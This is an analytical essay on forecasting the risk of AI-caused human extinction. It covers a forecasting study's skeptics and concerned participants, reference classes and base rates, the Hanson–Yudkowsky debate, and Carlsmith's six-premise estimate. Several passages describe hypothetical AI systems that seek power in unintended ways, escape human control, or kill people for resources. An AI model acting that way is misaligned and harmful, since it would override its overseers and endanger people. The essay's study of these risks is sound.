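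Wesley, a concerned participant, thought the basic case for extinction "just isn't that hard to understand": people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they do not know how to control what it would want. Someone who sees the situation this way will find it odd to be asked for extraordinary evidence of danger and will want to know why anyone expects things to turn out well.

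A person's estimate depends heavily on where they place the burden of proof. Someone who considers extinction the extraordinary claim will keep their estimate near zero because nobody has demonstrated that AI would cause it. That absence does little to lower a high estimate from someone who considers continued survival the extraordinary claim, because nobody has demonstrated a way to control such AI systems either. Two people could therefore read the same material for eight weeks and barely change their estimates. Teshi, a concerned participant, called the two starting points "default-success" and "default-failure", and pointed out that each side multiplies the probabilities of a different chain of events, one leading to extinction and the other to survival.

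### Why the skeptics doubted theory

The skeptics mainly objected that the future rarely follows a theory. Blake told Wesley on a call that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory is well grounded in something like mathematics. Blake did not dismiss the concerned forecasters' individual points, and doubted only that events would unfold as they described. Blake also quoted a remark from a paper about AI risk that researchers in most fields can check their arguments by observation or with mathematical models they trust, but that neither is available for AI risk. Gus had come to distrust thought experiments after spending a lot of time on them at college, and did not expect the two sides to settle the matter.

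Three skeptics said their biggest disagreement with the concerned forecasters was the length of the argument for an AI catastrophe. They thought that many specific things would have to go wrong, and that long sequences of specific events seldom happen.

Skeptics also expected change to be slow. Ash argued that any new technology in wide use by 2030 should already have a consumer market, and so thought virtual reality might be widely used by then but humanoid robots would not. Blake noted that people had often wrongly predicted that an old technology would disappear, because they underestimated how attached its users were to it. James said that their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because AI with general human-level ability would take longer to arrive than experts think, would then need time to develop bad goals, and would take a long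 time after that to kill everyone.

The skeptics' argument from how long earlier technologies took to spread is the closest of their reasons to a base rate. It also supports a low estimate of catastrophe by 2100 without implying that AI is safe, and the two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years than by 2100.

The skeptics also thought that the concerned paid too little attention to how people would respond to AI. Blake said that it was a mistake to look only at technical advances when politics and regulation would decide so much, and that humanity has a stronger instinct for self-preservation than the concerned seemed to think. Hank expected people to try to stop AI systems or shut them down if the systems began to behave in increasingly harmful ways.

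The skeptics used causal arguments as well as evidence from the past. Gus, who said that causal arguments deserve little trust, considered what goals a superintelligent AI might have and put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15%. Gus added that a few other skeptics would find even that too high. Gus's overall estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.5%. If the 15% assumes that such an AI exists, the rest of Gus's reasoning must have lowered the estimate by a factor of about 30. Gus also doubted that larger versions of existing systems would lead to superintelligence and did not think it inevitable by 2100.

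A discussion on the forum shows the two kinds of objection side by side. Blake had asked why an AI that wanted people gone would be in any hurry, since a system that does not age could sterilise humanity slowly. A moderator offered a theoretical answer:

1. The universe is expanding, so the resources that any agent can ever reach shrink over time.
2. An agent that wants as much as possible of something therefore loses by waiting.
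3. Humans who have built one such agent could build others, which would compete with it.
4. Getting rid of humans quickly might therefore be rational.

The moderator added that a real AI might not be this type of agent, in which case the argument would be nonsense. Flint, another skeptic, accepted that resources were being lost but concluded that the AI should ignore Earth and leave quickly, because almost all of the resources are elsewhere.

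Blake agreed that people can come up with scenarios in which an AI would hurry, but was "not persuaded those types of scenarios are likely". Blake also thought it implausible that a superintelligent system would use its power to hoard resources for some narrow purpose, because the most intelligent beings on Earth do not seem to behave that way. The first objection reflects an epistemic style, an unwillingness to give much weight to constructed scenarios. The second rests on a belief that intelligence tends to bring wider aims, which concerned forecasters could dispute even with someone who trusted theory completely. Flint's reply helps explain the distrust of constructed scenarios, since it used the moderator's own premise to argue for nearly the opposite behaviour.

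### Why the concerned set base rates aside

Concerned forecasters thought AI would change the world too much for base rates to be a good guide. Pascal wrote that base rates are "not very helpful" if AI leads to economic growth of 15% a year. Wesley told Blake that reference classes are less useful on this subject than they usually are in forecasting, and therefore preferred to argue directly about how AI would behave.

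Wesley also objected that different reference classes suggest different starting estimates, which should "at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". A forecaster who accepts this can still start from base rates, but will find it harder to justify starting at 0.1%.

The skeptics understood these complaints. Blake, a skeptic who had to state the other side's case, summarised it as skeptics being "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates". The concerned could also describe the outside view fairly. Stella, a concerned participant summarising the skeptics, noted that arguments for AI risk run through several steps without direct evidence and use vague concepts such as intelligence. Stella wrote that arguments like that "are often wrong", which applies a base rate to the arguments themselves by considering how often similar reasoning has turned out to be right.

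Concerned forecasters also drew on history. Teshi expected people to lose control to AI systems much more capable than they are, and thought the aims of those systems would then shape the planet, just as humans have shaped most of its surface more than other mammals have. Blake used the relationship between humans and other species to argue the opposite. People kill the cockroaches in their homes, but no society has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, and Blake found it hard to believe that anyone sensible would.

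Blake's comparison is an argument against the risk from an AI that sets out to exterminate people, but many of the concerned forecasters were worried about other scenarios. Riley argued that large infrastructure projects could kill people as a side effect, and that an AI might also take their energy and materials. Xander thought that an AI would want the atoms on the Earth's surface, including those in people, for other purposes. An AI could kill people in these ways without hunting them down. Both sides reasoned from how a more capable species treats others, but they disagreed about whether its indifference is safe. The record that the concerned forecasters found unhelpful was mainly that of earlier technologies and how slowly they changed the world.

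Rosenberg and colleagues stress that everyone accepted that both ways of reasoning can fail. The concerned forecasters knew that people have often predicted huge social changes from technologies that ended up mattering little. The skeptics knew that no reference class is perfect, especially for unusual events, and that major changes sometimes come quickly.

### Where the difference in style might come from

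Rosenberg and colleagues say they do not know why some people use theoretical arguments to predict novel events while others rely on reference classes. They suggest that knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives may all play a part, but they did not test these explanations. They present the worldview findings as observations because a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. They list beliefs that "seem more common" in one group, with quotations, but mostly do not report how many people held each one. The main exception is that they report three skeptics put the long chain of events first among their disagreements.

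Such counts matter more because views differed within the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that they were probably measuring many sets of views about AI risk rather than two. As with the tournament, nobody has compared reasoning style with estimates inside each group, and with eleven people in each, any such comparison would be rough.

The two groups may have differed in personality. The skeptics spent more time on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and kept in close touch by email, which might mean that they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned were more open to new experiences. But the organisers had chosen the skeptics partly for the quality of their written reasons and their helpfulness in an earlier tournament, so that selection may explain their diligence.

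Each group expected to learn more if experts on its own side changed their minds than if experts on the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign of new evidence, and discounted the judgment of people whose reasoning they already thought flawed. The researchers take this as evidence that the disagreement goes beyond facts about AI. The difference in trust could also be a result of the disagreement, since people have a reason to trust a group less if they think it has got AI badly wrong.

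In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said there was significant evidence for the worldview explanation, a stronger claim than the report's qualitative observations can support. He also suggested that asking whether the world came close to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War could help test the explanation. Concerned forecasters might think it did and skeptics that it did not, in which case the groups would disagree about how fragile the world is even on a subject unrelated to AI. But that would be a difference in belief, and people who agreed about the Cold War could still disagree about how much weight to give a theoretical argument.

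## Choosing a reference class for AI catastrophe

Anyone who bases a low estimate on the lack of past catastrophes has to answer Wesley's objection that different reference classes suggest different starting estimates, because somebody had to choose the class in which none occurred. The base-rate argument has three premises:

1. AI belongs to a class R of comparable things.
2. Catastrophe followed in a fraction f of the members of R.
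3. Nothing known about AI sets it apart from the rest of R enough to justify departing from f.

If all three hold, the probability of an AI catastrophe is about f. But choosing R to make one premise safe tends to weaken another. AI is clearly a new technology, but so is the zip fastener, and it is hard to argue that nothing sets AI apart from zips. Machines that outperform people at every intellectual task would be a much closer match, but none have existed, so that class has no frequency.

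### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every individual has many properties, so it belongs to many classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). An Englishman with consumption belongs to both classes, and the two statistics support opposite conclusions about whether he should live there.

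Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who defined probability as frequency, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. By this rule, Venn's patient should look for records of English people with consumption. The rule works less well for AI because the narrowest classes contain no past cases, and wider ones such as "new technologies" and "newcomers more intelligent than the species already there" overlap without either containing the other. Neither is the narrower class, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

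Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem also affects people who do not define probability as frequency. He argued that other theories of probability either face their own version of it or give so little guidance that it is unclear why anyone should act on the probabilities. He suggested treating every probability as conditional. Catastrophe then has one probability given that AI is a new technology and another given that AI is a more intelligent competitor, and the two can differ without contradiction. Hájek conceded that this does not tell people which probability should guide their beliefs, which a forecaster of AI catastrophe needs to know.

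Car insurers have an easier task, because a company with a million customers can see which groupings predict claims. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case.

### Natural extinction

The lowest estimates come from the rate at which species die out naturally. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite estimates for mammals of up to 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about 0.013% for any one species over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a similar background rate for vertebrates of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, which gives 0.015% over the same period.

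Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mainly wanted to know how high humanity's own risk of natural extinction could be. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they treat any higher risk as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the probable limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

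Over 74 years, these limits come to 0.53%, 0.085% and 0.0085%. The true natural risk could be far below these ceilings. The limits also apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say there is no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face, and they name artificial general intelligence among the technologies whose risks people should be cautious about dismissing. It is therefore a mistake to apply the natural rate to AI, which does not belong to this reference class.

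"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to compare human-made risk with natural risk. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the paper's most cautious upper limit on natural extinction risk. The calculation combines a politician's guess with an assumed fraction, but even much smaller figures would put human-made risk well above the probable natural risk.

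Few forecasters seem to use the natural extinction rate unadjusted. Even the skeptics' final median of 0.12%, which also counts permanent collapse, is above 0.085%, the probable upper bound on the natural rate.

### Earlier technologies and failed prophecies

No technology has yet caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. But a short run of safe outcomes does not show that a bad one is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, is a standard way to handle this. It begins by treating every possible frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s occurrences in n trials, the expected frequency is

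(s + 1) / (n + 2).

If none of n earlier technologies caused a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/(n + 2) chance of causing one. Ten harmless technologies give 8.3%, a hundred give 1%, and a thousand give 0.1%. The forecaster therefore has to decide how many earlier inventions were comparable to AI. A list of inventions that informed people once feared might end humanity would be short, so the estimate would be high. Adding more inventions lowers the estimate, but most of the additions never threatened anyone.

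Which years we count matters just as much. If each year is a trial, the rule puts the chance of extinction in the next m years at m/(n + m + 1) after n years without extinction. Counting from the first nuclear explosion in 1945, n is 81 and the chance of extinction by 2100 is 47%. Counting from the origin of *Homo sapiens*, n is 200,000 and the chance is 0.037%. The 47% isn't credible, because it results from the rule's starting assumption, which implies a 50% chance of extinction in 1945 alone.

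Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), used a different starting assumption from Laplace's, one that puts more weight on frequencies close to 0 or 1. After n trials with no occurrences, it gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1), about half of Laplace's figure when n is large. His estimates for a threatening invention run from 0.6% to 6.3%, depending on how he drew up the list. He also calculated the extinction rate per invention above which the harmless record would have had less than a 1% chance of occurring. This was 5.5% for his longest list and 49% for his shortest. A short list of harmless inventions is therefore weak evidence that a new one isn't very dangerous.

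Predictions of doom form another class. A contributor to LessWrong once dismissed the idea of an AI-driven transformation because it belonged among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", none of which had supposedly come true. By Laplace's rule, a thousand failed prophecies would give the next one about a 0.1% chance of coming true. But this record measures the reliability of prophets. If prophecies are unrelated to what happens, a new one is no reason to raise or lower an estimate of the danger, so the forecaster still needs another source for that estimate.

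### Species that met a more capable one

The concerned participants' main example, the extinction of large animals after humans arrived, gives the highest figures. Citing the fossil literature, Freitas-Groff reports that about half of large-animal species, and two thirds of the genera, died out between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, soon after humans reached them. If AI would be to humans what humans were to those animals, the starting estimate is 50%. That estimate assumes superhuman AI exists, so a forecaster who thinks it has an even chance of arriving by 2100 should halve the estimate to 25%.

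Freitas-Groff then considers whether humans are the only relevant newcomers. Great apes and other primates are also intelligent, and he knows of none besides humans that caused widespread extinctions. Dividing the 50% among the eight great ape species gives 6.25% for each, and dividing it among about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. The fossils are the same in every case, but the figure depends on whether the forecaster counts the arrival of gorillas as a comparable event, which in turn depends on which aspect of intelligence makes a species dangerous.

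The extinct species may also be a poor match for humans. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, a wide geographic range, a large population and a varied diet protect a species, while large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with higher risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, similarly points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the many environments people inhabit. A reference class of widespread animals with varied diets would probably have lost far fewer species than the large animals did. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also note that our own lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction, and those species are the closest match to us.

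Timing is another difficulty. If the losses had been steady over the 36,000 years, a species would have had about a 0.14% chance of dying out in any 74-year period. Losses within a single region were faster than that, but they usually took longer than a few decades. Freitas-Groff gets a high figure for a short period by assuming that a superhuman AI would act faster than humans did, and he converts years into equivalent amounts of computation. The assumption is reasonable, but it is a claim about how AI would work, so the estimate no longer rests on counting cases alone.

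The table collects the results. The counts of technologies and prophecies are illustrative.

| Reference class | Record | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species, natural causes | Up to 1.8 extinctions a year per million species | 0.013% |
| Humans, natural causes | 200,000 years of survival | Probably below 0.085%, almost certainly below 0.53% |
| Prophecies of doom | None true in 1,000 | 0.1% |
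| Earlier technologies | No extinction from 100 | 1% |
| Earlier technologies, short list | No extinction from 10 | 8% |
| Large animals after humans arrived | Half of species lost | 50%, if superhuman AI arrives and acts quickly |
| The same losses, averaged over all primates | One primate species in 450 to blame | 0.11%, on the same conditions |

The highest figure is more than 3,000 times the lowest.

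### What survivors can count

Any reference class made up of humanity's own past dangers contains zero extinctions, however dangerous the past was, because if one of those dangers had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect. It also means that no prophecy of human extinction could ever be recorded as correct.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much observer selection distorts their upper limits on the extinction rate. They supposed that early humans had to pass a further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the record, and they corrected for the fact that only lineages that passed it could do so. If the step has a constant chance of happening each year, the correction raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however improbable the step. If the extinction rate were high, the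 few lineages that reached the step would mostly have reached it early, and would look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low rate.

The correction fails if the step always takes about the same very long time, because then no lineage could complete it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this unlikely. Some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, which suggests that the timing varied considerably. They also found that their limits were consistent with records that do not depend on human survival, such as the lifespans of other human species and the frequency of mass extinctions.

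This reassurance is harder to extend to technology. Under Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' approach, every safe year since 1945 counts as evidence, because people who could study the record already existed then. Someone could object that anyone counting safe years in 2026 must live in a world that survived until then, so they were bound to observe survival since 1945, and it is no evidence of safety. A forecaster who accepts this objection has no trials to count, so Laplace's rule gives its starting assumption of 50%.

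The distortion is much smaller for disasters that leave many survivors. Billions of people would remember a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the threshold in the 2022 tournament. The lack of any such catastrophe from new technology is therefore better evidence of safety than the lack of extinction.

### Combining the classes

A forecaster who cannot settle on one class can use several and average them. Freitas-Groff did this, believing that nobody had attempted it for superhuman AI before. He estimated the chance of human extinction from five kinds of evidence, with dozens of separate measures among them, and gave the most weight to species that met a more intelligent one. For each class he calculated two averages:

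| Class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Species that met a more intelligent one | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Incidents with existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.03% |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, and the largest values dominate it. The geometric mean averages estimates by their proportions, so one tiny value can lower it greatly. For 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next lowest value. His two overall means differ by a factor of nearly 120, so two people could accept all his data and weights and still disagree by that much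 because they preferred different averages. That gap is almost as large as the one between the skeptics' and concerned participants' medians, which differ by a factor of more than 160.

His starting estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes. He describes them as estimates for 2070, but his method measures the risk in the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears. A forecaster who expects it to arrive later, or never, should lower them. Some of the inputs are also weak. He calls the estimate from existing AI incidents a "tenuous and poor fit", and it is doubtful that a recalled car resembles an AI that escapes human control.

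Freitas-Groff's second set of estimates covers the share of the resources now available to people that AI would come to control. The estimates range from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%. He based them on the share of land that humans occupy, the assets of governments and corporations, and the share of inventions that transformed society. Some definitions of existential catastrophe include permanent loss of control even if everyone survives, and he expects the total existential risk to fall between the two sets of figures. Wider definitions of catastrophe tend to give higher base rates.

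Base rates therefore produce a low estimate when combined with certain reference classes, a narrow definition of catastrophe and an average that favours small values, but not by themselves. They do not easily support very high estimates either, since Freitas-Groff found that most of his classes do not imply that extinction is more likely than not. He responds to the complaint that each side will pick the class it likes by noting that the exercise shows which class a high or low estimate depends on. People who estimate a high risk, for example, have to rely on what humans did to other animals. This helps to identify where people disagree, though it does not show who is right.

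### Hanson and Yudkowsky on unprecedented events

The debate over reference classes for AI predates the forecasting studies. In *Friendliness Factors* and the blog posts that followed it (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2008), the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning about AI, argued about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. Hanson said their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

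Hanson's own reference class was four sudden accelerations in growth, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago. From their spacing he inferred that another was perhaps overdue. The transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double in a week to a month. *Economics Of The Singularity*, also published in 2008, by IEEE Spectrum, sets out the economic theory behind this forecast. So a forecaster who relies on the past can predict enormous change. The part Hanson thought unlikely was that one machine would suddenly become dominant and cause it.

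Yudkowsky replied that the outside view suits only some problems. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket from known physical laws, without data from earlier flights. For problems that resemble many earlier ones, such as whether a student will finish an essay early, past results predict better than detailed plans. For something new, where the underlying causes have changed, he thought both methods fail. He recommended a "weak inside view" for these cases, which means working out the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the argument is much stronger on one side.

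Yudkowsky's example was Moore's Law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a computer chip. Engineers thinking at human speed produced that trend. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the engineering, he argued, the old growth rate would no longer be a good guide. He was confident that progress would speed up but would not say by how much. In effect, he was rejecting the third premise of the base-rate argument, because he thought a change in the causes sets the new case apart from the old ones.

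Hanson defended his approach by saying that he trusted concepts with a track record. Economists have applied their ideas about growth to many different events, whereas Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had worked out himself and that few other analysts had adopted. Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that they worked. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of a historical case in which the two methods had given different answers and the weak inside view had proved right, though he said he might not know enough history.

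In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky objected to people who use the phrase "outside view" to end a discussion. He argued that the experiments favouring the outside view concern tasks like homework, where the new case and the earlier ones are all alike, as if drawn from one barrel. The inventions of farming and self-improving AI, he argued, are not alike in this way. He called the exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis" and, to make his point, offered his own class, containing the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which implied that people who expect things to go on as before will look far too conservative. He added that whatever happened with AI, someone could say afterwards which past event it had resembled.

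Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Outside views use surface features that people have found useful many times, while inside views use internal features and longer chains of inference. On this account, both men used concepts of both kinds and disagreed about how far to trust particular ones.

Yudkowsky's criticism of stretched reference classes is persuasive, because evidence about homework is little help in judging whether farming is a good guide to AI. But the weak inside view also limits what he can claim. If it supports only loose, qualitative conclusions, it can justify taking a sudden rise in AI's power seriously, but not choosing a probability of 10% over 3%.

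### Naming the method, or giving up the number

Kokotajlo responded to such disputes by proposing that people stop using the term "outside view" and name the method they mean. A forecaster who now writes "on the outside view, 0.1%" would have to say whether the figure comes from a thousand comparable technologies, none of which caused a catastrophe, from a group of experts, or from a trend. Readers could then ask whether there really are a thousand comparable technologies. The proposal is easy to adopt and would make many estimates easier to check, but it does not help people choose between reference classes that are already clearly named.

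Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no suitable reference class exists for human extinction from AI. They accept that no forecast has a single correct class, and say the difference between this forecast and others is "a matter of degree, not kind". Past coin tosses predict future ones very reliably. For car accidents, different sets of past data might change an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder to classify, though the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argues that even a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI far harder to classify than these events. They reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as classes, because none of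 them bears on whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact that wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from their frequency to that of large ones. The extrapolation works because the system is purely physical. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no comparable relationship connects small AI accidents to human extinction.

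They argue that a forecaster's record cannot make up for the missing reference class, because ordinary scores barely reflect errors about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Being 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Good scores on everyday questions therefore cannot show whether someone who says 1% for AI extinction should have said one in a million.

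Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of the classes covers the whole path to an AI catastrophe, but a class can still inform one step. The fate of large animals is not evidence about whether superhuman AI will exist, but it may be evidence about what would follow if it did and had different aims from ours. Their argument also undermines low estimates as much as high ones, since if no class exists, 0.1% has no better support than 20%. They think existing estimates are probably too high, for reasons such as the kind of people who take up AI research and a scoring rule that penalizes underestimates of rare events much more than overestimates. Those reasons might justify lowering a forecast, but not to any particular figure. When they compare AI risk to a claim that aliens will soon land, they assume that the evidence for the two is similarly poor, which people worried about AI would dispute.

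### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) keeps the probability of catastrophe as one measure. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask forecasters how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

He explains this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. They know that at least one side in six has a star, so their "Belief" in a star is 1/6. They know that only two sides are blank, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. Based only on the sides they have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures their ignorance.

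An AI forecaster can give the same information as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). He applies this to the initial medians in the 2023 study, which were 0.1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned group. The skeptics might have had C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, and the concerned group C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. Their probabilities would then differ 250-fold although both groups saw equally strong evidence for catastrophe, because they would disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they did not know. These values are hypothetical, because nobody asked the participants for them.

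The approach suits reference classes well because it records doubt about the comparison, which a single probability would leave out. A forecaster who sees a 50% loss among large animals but considers the comparison only 10% reliable can assign 0.05 to catastrophe, 0.05 to no catastrophe, and 0.9 to ignorance.

There are several objections, some of which Lohn raises himself. People would still be putting numbers on something they do not know, and they have had more practice with probabilities than with Belief and Plausibility. Results also depend on how an analyst combines the experts. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each expert's assessment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, and another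 gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn considers it an important shortcoming that there are several methods with varied and sometimes strange results. He also warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability, so policymakers should not read them as a simple range.

The conversion to a probability also has a weakness. In one of Lohn's examples, an expert assigns 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 against it, and the remaining 0.996 to ignorance. The conversion gives a 25% probability of catastrophe because it leaves out the ignorance and uses only the ratio of the two small numbers. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give about 50%.

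A high Plausibility may also mean very little, because any event, however far-fetched, will score close to 100% if nobody has gathered evidence against it. Lohn suggests that alarmingly large Plausibility figures could motivate more aggressive policy on AI. A skeptic would reply that this puts the burden of proof on those who doubt the danger.

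## Whether many-step causal arguments can be trusted

A forecaster who cannot find a suitable reference class can reason from causes instead. Many people distrust long causal arguments, and three skeptics in the 2023 study named the length of the chain as their biggest disagreement with the concerned group. The case for distrust has four premises:

1. The catastrophe happens in the way described only if every step happens, so each added step lowers the probability.
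2. Nobody can test the most important steps before the catastrophe itself.
3. Vivid detail makes a story feel likelier, when it should make the story seem less likely.
4. People seek out persuasive arguments for doom, and pass them on, more than they do rebuttals.

If all four hold, a many-step argument will tend to convince people more than it should, and a careful forecaster will lower the estimate it produces.

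Each uncertain step added to a causal argument lowers the probability that all the steps happen. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance, given the steps before them, have only a 35% chance of all happening. Catastrophe by that route then has at most a 35% chance, but catastrophe overall could be more likely if there are other routes.

The complaint about testing is common among people who build AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they expected *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, to be full of evidence for the claim in its title, and that it is not. The three have an interest in the answer, because they founded an AI company whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. Their complaint is also truer of some steps than of others. It will be clear long before any disaster whether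 developers have built capable AI systems that make and carry out plans, but once an AI system had taken permanent control of the world, it would be too late for a revised forecast to matter.

### Why detailed stories persuade

Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of the effect of detail in 1983. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

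Professional forecasters have also made the error of rating a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone. At a conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, presumably because the invasion gave a reason for the suspension. Accounts of AI catastrophe also give a reason for each step, so a reader who judges the whole story by its coherence will probably overestimate its probability.

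Tversky and Derek Koehler added a related idea, support theory, in 1994. They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that the same event gets a higher probability when its description lists the possibilities. People who separately estimate the shares of deaths due to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes tend to reach a higher total than people who estimate the share due to natural causes as a whole. A list of engineered pathogens, nuclear war and nanobots can therefore make an AI catastrophe seem more likely without adding any evidence. Listing reasons for safety, such as regulation, off switches and armed resistance, can likewise make safety seem more likely.

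Carlsmith (2021), who is himself on the concerned side, supports the worry about which arguments spread. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, he admits that the people he talked to most about the subject were mostly worried about it already. He expected this to distort his thinking in ways he could not easily correct. Suppose a hundred people study an argument for doom and five find it convincing. Those five may write essays and change careers, while most of the others return to other work. A newcomer will then read five essays in favour and hardly any against.

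This is a good reason to give little weight to the number of people who write in support of an argument. It is a weaker reason to reject the argument, because selection does not make any of the steps false. Selection also favors rebuttals, since companies that sell AI have the money and motive to promote them.

### Carlsmith's calculation

As critics of vague stories ask, Carlsmith split his argument into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He set a deadline of 2070 so that many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

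| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
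| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines "existential catastrophe" as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This is broader than the definition in the 2023 study because it includes outcomes in which many people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

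He was least confident in his figures for premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, he expected it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He was much less sure how hard it would be to make one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, particularly since he expected testing to expose many problems and developers to fear lawsuits and public anger. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control. He still thought a world that had let things go that far would be in serious trouble.

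Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives some protection against the conjunction fallacy, because the product can never be higher than the lowest of them. Adding detail could not have raised Carlsmith's total above 40%, his lowest estimate for any step.

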